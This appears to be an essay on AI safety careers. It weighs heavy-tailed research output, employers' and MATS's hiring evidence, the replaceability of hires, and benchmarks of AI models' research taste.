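Suppose output across researchers follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Such a distribution tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. The standard deviation of the logarithm, sigma, determines how much researchers differ in output.

| | Sigma = 1 | Sigma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total from the top 1% | 9% | 37% |
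| Share of the total from the bottom 90% | 61% | 24% |
| Median person's output, as a fraction of the mean | 0.61 | 0.14 |

With a sigma of 1, a field of 1,000 people gets 9% of its output from its ten most productive researchers and 61% from the 900 least productive. Each of the ten produces about 14 times as much as the average person among the 900, but the field would lose far more output without the 900 than without the ten. With a sigma of 2, the ratio is about 140 to 1, and the ten produce more than the 900 combined. The physicists' career citations correspond to a sigma of about 0.87. If citations exaggerate differences in useful work, the sigma for useful work in physics is lower than that.

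All of this assumes that researchers' contributions add up. They plausibly do in red teaming, but may not in theoretical work. If solving alignment takes one insight that only a very rare person can have, a thousand slightly less capable people would contribute nothing to the solution, even if they wrote good papers.

Even then, the field might want to recruit widely. Suppose it needs at least one person above some threshold, and each entrant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that person. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 entrants is above the threshold is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It is under 10% with 100 entrants and 95% with 3,000. *My notes on searching for outliers* argues more generally that every extra draw from a heavy-tailed pool raises the chance of finding an outlier.

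The field must also recognise the person it finds. If it overlooks nine such people out of ten and gives the job to somebody else, the 63% chance falls to about 10%. The other 999 entrants may make things worse by taking up mentors' time or publishing so much that the one good idea is hard to find. The entrants' chances are also not independent if they all take the same introductory course and learn the same mistakes.

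Selecting people well could reduce the number who need training. If an organisation could pick out 100 people who each had a 1 in 100 chance of success, it would again have about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, while training a tenth as many people. But a poor selection process could reject the person it was meant to find. A commenter in *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact* doubts that the kind of process effective altruist organisations would run could have picked Einstein when he was an unknown patent clerk without connections. Given 1,000 applicants, the commenter would support 20 individually if the selectors were excellent, but thinks it might be better to reach 100 through workshops if the selectors were merely good.

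### Richard Ngo's change of mind

Richard Ngo, whose 2023 career advice the first section described, has since moved towards recruiting only the very best. He had earlier set out his disagreements with a heavy-tailed view of impact in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, written after a debate with Ben Pace. In a later forum comment, Ngo wrote that he had not really believed in heavy-tailed impact. He had assumed that the people who took AI seriously early on, and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, had mostly been lucky, but he now thinks they were good. He has lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people in the hope that something comes of it, and he believes that those who need a softened message or social proof before they join can seldom think clearly about the problem. He also thinks the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately people who arrived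 very early.

One reply supported him, saying that none of the people its writer most respected had needed outreach. Another suspected that luck had played a larger part. About a dozen people who attended that writer's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. That looks more like friends influencing friends than a dozen people independently working out that AI was dangerous. Ngo himself suggested that the founders also seem so impressive because they are working within a framework they built.

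A third participant agreed that a few people produce most of the progress on hard problems, but argued that filtering for them takes a lot of resources and is error-prone. Very able people may never hear the important arguments unless somebody spreads them widely, and misinformed people easily discourage competent people who lack confidence. Ngo's history supports this argument, since he says he needed a lot of social proof before he got involved.

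The same participant had hosted about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and judged that only two of those people understood the central ideas of alignment well enough. This is one person's judgement of a small group, and understanding the ideas is much easier than solving the problem. But if no test could have identified those two beforehand, inviting all 60 may have been a sensible way to find them.

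## What employers and training programmes report

Employers describe the ability they want in more concrete terms than "genius". 80,000 Hours collected some of their rough tests of fit in guidance from about 2023. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk immediately to anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

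A few hundred hours is about two months of full-time work. A beginner would need long preparation to pass either test, but many professional software engineers would not. Candidates who passed got only an interview.

The bar for theory was higher. 80,000 Hours reports the test of whether someone could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme. It also reports that the Alignment Research Center looked for creativity, experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. The centre did not require a research background. These standards exclude most graduates, but ten leading doctoral programmes together enrol well over a hundred new students a year, and few people would call all of them geniuses.

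The coding tests are the most outdated. Some AI companies now have agents write entire features, so producing one in a few weeks is weaker evidence of a candidate's ability than it was in 2023. Employers learn more by checking whether the candidate can recognise when an agent's code is bad.

### Whom safety teams want to hire

Rohin Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that his DeepMind team increasingly needed implementers, whom he described as people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" rather than find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

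Shah's reason was that a product like Gemini, DeepMind's main model, is hard to change. A single set of model weights has to follow instructions, run fast, work in several languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes the model safer can make it worse at something that seems unrelated. Somebody has to find those side effects and show colleagues that the change is harmless. This takes more software engineering, relative to machine learning research, than the team's work did two years earlier. Shah still wanted conceptual ability and research taste, because the same person must design a good test of the change and avoid tuning the system to pass that test.

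This is one team, and it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time. But it is good evidence that even a leading safety team doesn't only want people with brilliant ideas. That doesn't mean beginners can easily get in. According to interviews by MATS, the jobs that put safety research into production require senior engineering skills, which people usually build over years in industry, and companies fill most of these jobs from their own engineering staff.

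MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, has twice interviewed people across the field about whom they need. Its 2024 study introduced the terms Iterator (someone who runs experiments within an agenda), Connector (someone who creates new agendas) and Amplifier (someone who makes others more effective). Employers mostly wanted Iterators, and few were looking for Connectors. John Teichman, who carried out the second study, explained that most organisations start with one Connector who has an agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. The low demand for Connectors is therefore weak evidence of how much the field needs new agendas, because an organisation built around one person's idea has no reason to advertise for someone with a different one.

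For the second study, Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations again strongly preferred Iterators, but they couldn't take on many of the talented juniors who applied because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spend hired very selectively, choosing people who could work with little guidance. Because they needed to avoid hiring mistakes, they gave most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications.

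A team that cannot supervise anyone may sensibly prefer a solid researcher with five years' experience to a brilliant 22-year-old. It may also choose someone a friend recommends over a more capable stranger. Some interviewees thought that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether a researcher can work well without close supervision.

Both studies record impressions, and MATS took no measurements. MATS chose the organisations itself, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and trains people for these jobs. It has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, although Teichman thinks the three roles still describe the field fairly well.

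### What happens to people who complete a programme

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded active start-ups in those areas. This is limited evidence that ordinary people can succeed, because MATS had already picked these alumni from a much larger group. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. Earlier rounds were easier to get into. Kidd, MATS's chief executive, once put the acceptance rate at about 15%.

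If a programme admits the people who were most likely to find jobs anyway, most of its alumni will find jobs even if it teaches them nothing. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes for evidence that could separate the effect of selection from the effect of training. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She also noted that 30% of the MATS alumni in one survey would have taken part without a stipend, and she suspects that people with that much motivation would often have entered the field regardless. She wrote that MATS may be measuring the results of its selection process and reporting them as the effect of the programme.

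Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, who should be about equally able. Programmes already have the scores, but most admit so few people that they would have to pool their data.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. He pointed to a survey in which 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Both figures are based on participants' own guesses, and fewer than half of the alumni answered.

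The best-documented success is probably Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and was co-founded by MATS alumni. One of its founders, Marius Hobbhahn, said Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which MATS alumni also co-founded, thought its research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. Apollo shows that someone can go from a training programme to founding an important organisation, but not how often this happens, and programmes naturally publicise their successes. Nobody has established how unusual Apollo's founders are, so their success also doesn't show that people of ordinary ability can do the same.

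Programmes also struggle to predict who will do best. *MATS fellow selection* found that scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated the fellows. The full application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures probably understate how well applications predict ratings, because mentors rated only the people who got in, after the weakest applicants had been rejected.

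Thomas-Walters cites a similar case, in which a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often shifted by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A commenter from ML4Good, another training programme, was more confident. They thought that the best three participants in a typical group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that nobody from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted had ever been among the best. The two accounts are compatible, because selectors may be able to tell who is unlikely to excel without being able to tell which of the remaining candidates will.

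A few rejections are therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the field. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* was written by a safety researcher whom OpenAI twice rejected for an internship without an interview. Other programmes are also easier to enter than MATS. SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors on research projects, accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The second group may have been keener or better prepared, but SPAR judges each application separately and advises people to apply to several projects.

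### Who would do the job otherwise

A person can do a job well and still make little difference by taking it. Suppose a safety team has one post, and the best applicant would do work worth 100 units a year and the second-best 95. The best applicant adds only 5 units a year by accepting the job. The runner-up may then take another safety job and displace a third person, who displaces a fourth, until somebody goes to work in another field. If money or supervision limits the number of posts, one more good applicant does not create another.

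*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* applies the same reasoning to training. A placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have joined it anyway and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. Some people complete more than one fellowship and others leave, but the field would still have to grow extraordinarily fast to employ them all.

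The gap between the first and second candidates could still be large. If research output has a heavy tail, the best applicant might produce 100 units of value and the runner-up 40. But if the employer can't tell which is which, it may hire the weaker one, and an applicant who is equally unsure should expect to add much less than 60 units by getting the job.

Thomas-Walters has seen no public test of whether the field is short of people or short of posts. Data on how long vacancies stay open and why searches fail would do much to answer the question. Until somebody publishes such data, a capable engineer has some reason to prefer a post that an employer has failed to fill for a year over one at a famous team with hundreds of applicants. Someone who helps an employer fill a post sooner also adds the months of work the employer would otherwise have lost.

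### Managers, communicators and founders

Replaceability matters less for people who let a team hire others. If a manager enables a team to take on five researchers it would otherwise have turned away, the manager deserves some credit for all five researchers' work. This is the best argument for training more people who are not primarily researchers. In its second study, MATS found growing demand for Amplifiers to support research, run projects that involve several organisations, and turn technical findings into action.

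Communication matters most in governance, where people have to explain technical subjects to non-experts. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Policy specialists also need to know things they can't learn from reading, such as when to raise a proposal and how to build relationships with both parties. The interviewees also wanted people who could work with opponents and accept partial wins. Mathematical talent may not make someone better at any of these things.

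Kidd thinks the AI safety field is growing more slowly than it could because it has too few strong founders, grantmakers and "field-builders", who recruit and train people. Founders can create jobs instead of competing for them, although they may compete with other founders for funding and staff.

These jobs are hard to get too. MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations roles. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* describes a panel in May 2026 called "AI Safety Needs Generalists", at which some attendees grew frustrated because a new programme for generalists had just rejected them. Employers can turn away hundreds of applicants and still be short of staff if few of them have the right experience. In policy, for example, Teichman found demand for people who understand AI safety and know how to get things done inside an institution. Kidd thinks many jobs in finance, law and human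 resources don't need specialist knowledge of AI safety, which should make them easier for experienced professionals to enter.

In Kidd's first month in AI safety, someone told him that newcomers have to work out "what tier of god-tier you are". He took this as a warning that a physics doctorate and three years running a student group did not mean he could do the research. He now leads one of the field's main training programmes. He doesn't believe the research requires a doctorate, and hopes the field will find room for more people.

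### When AI systems design the experiments

Teichman's interviewees expected automation to raise the level of skill people need. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed its code badly, but juniors often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

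AI systems have since become much better at part of what MATS calls research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. The models proposed experiments for eight problems in AI research and development, including choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much processor time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

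Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but as few as two attempted any given task, so each best attempt came from a small group. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

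Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Most combined known methods, as the better models' submissions did. A model's failure to invent something in 40 hours of processor time therefore doesn't suggest that it is worse than a professional researcher.

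The experts' one advantage was in judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. The tasks also suited the models because each had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

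TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it does not test whether the problem was worth choosing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that in *TASTE*, which Baig worked on as a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the judgements of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those judgements on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers matched them an estimated 77% of the time.

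The researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only confident judgements with a large gap between the two scores. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which research will reduce risk. If experienced researchers disagree this much about which projects are good, employers who say they hire for research taste may have trouble recognising it.

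MATS's expectation is therefore too broad. Someone who is good at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem already competes with cheaper AI models, which will soon be much better at it if TasteVal's trend continues. People still seem better at deciding which problem to work on, working out how to measure progress when nobody has supplied a score, and noticing when an apparent success is noise. It is uncertain how long that will last, since Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% when Baig and colleagues compared proposals that addressed different questions.

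Work that depends on institutions may change more slowly. Shah thinks AI could greatly speed up technical safety research, but he told Wiblin he was much less sure about governance, where the work takes different skills and people may not want to use AI in this way. Speeding up governance was one of two things he would consider doing if he had to change career.

Automation could also make the shortage of mentors worse. Junior researchers have usually learned judgement by running other people's experiments, and if organisations stop hiring them for that, fewer will become senior researchers. But newcomers can now hand much of the coding to an agent and spend the time choosing a question, predicting the result and checking whether they were right. A run the size of TasteVal's costs a few hundred dollars, and a small experiment costs far less, so people can get this practice before anyone hires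 them.
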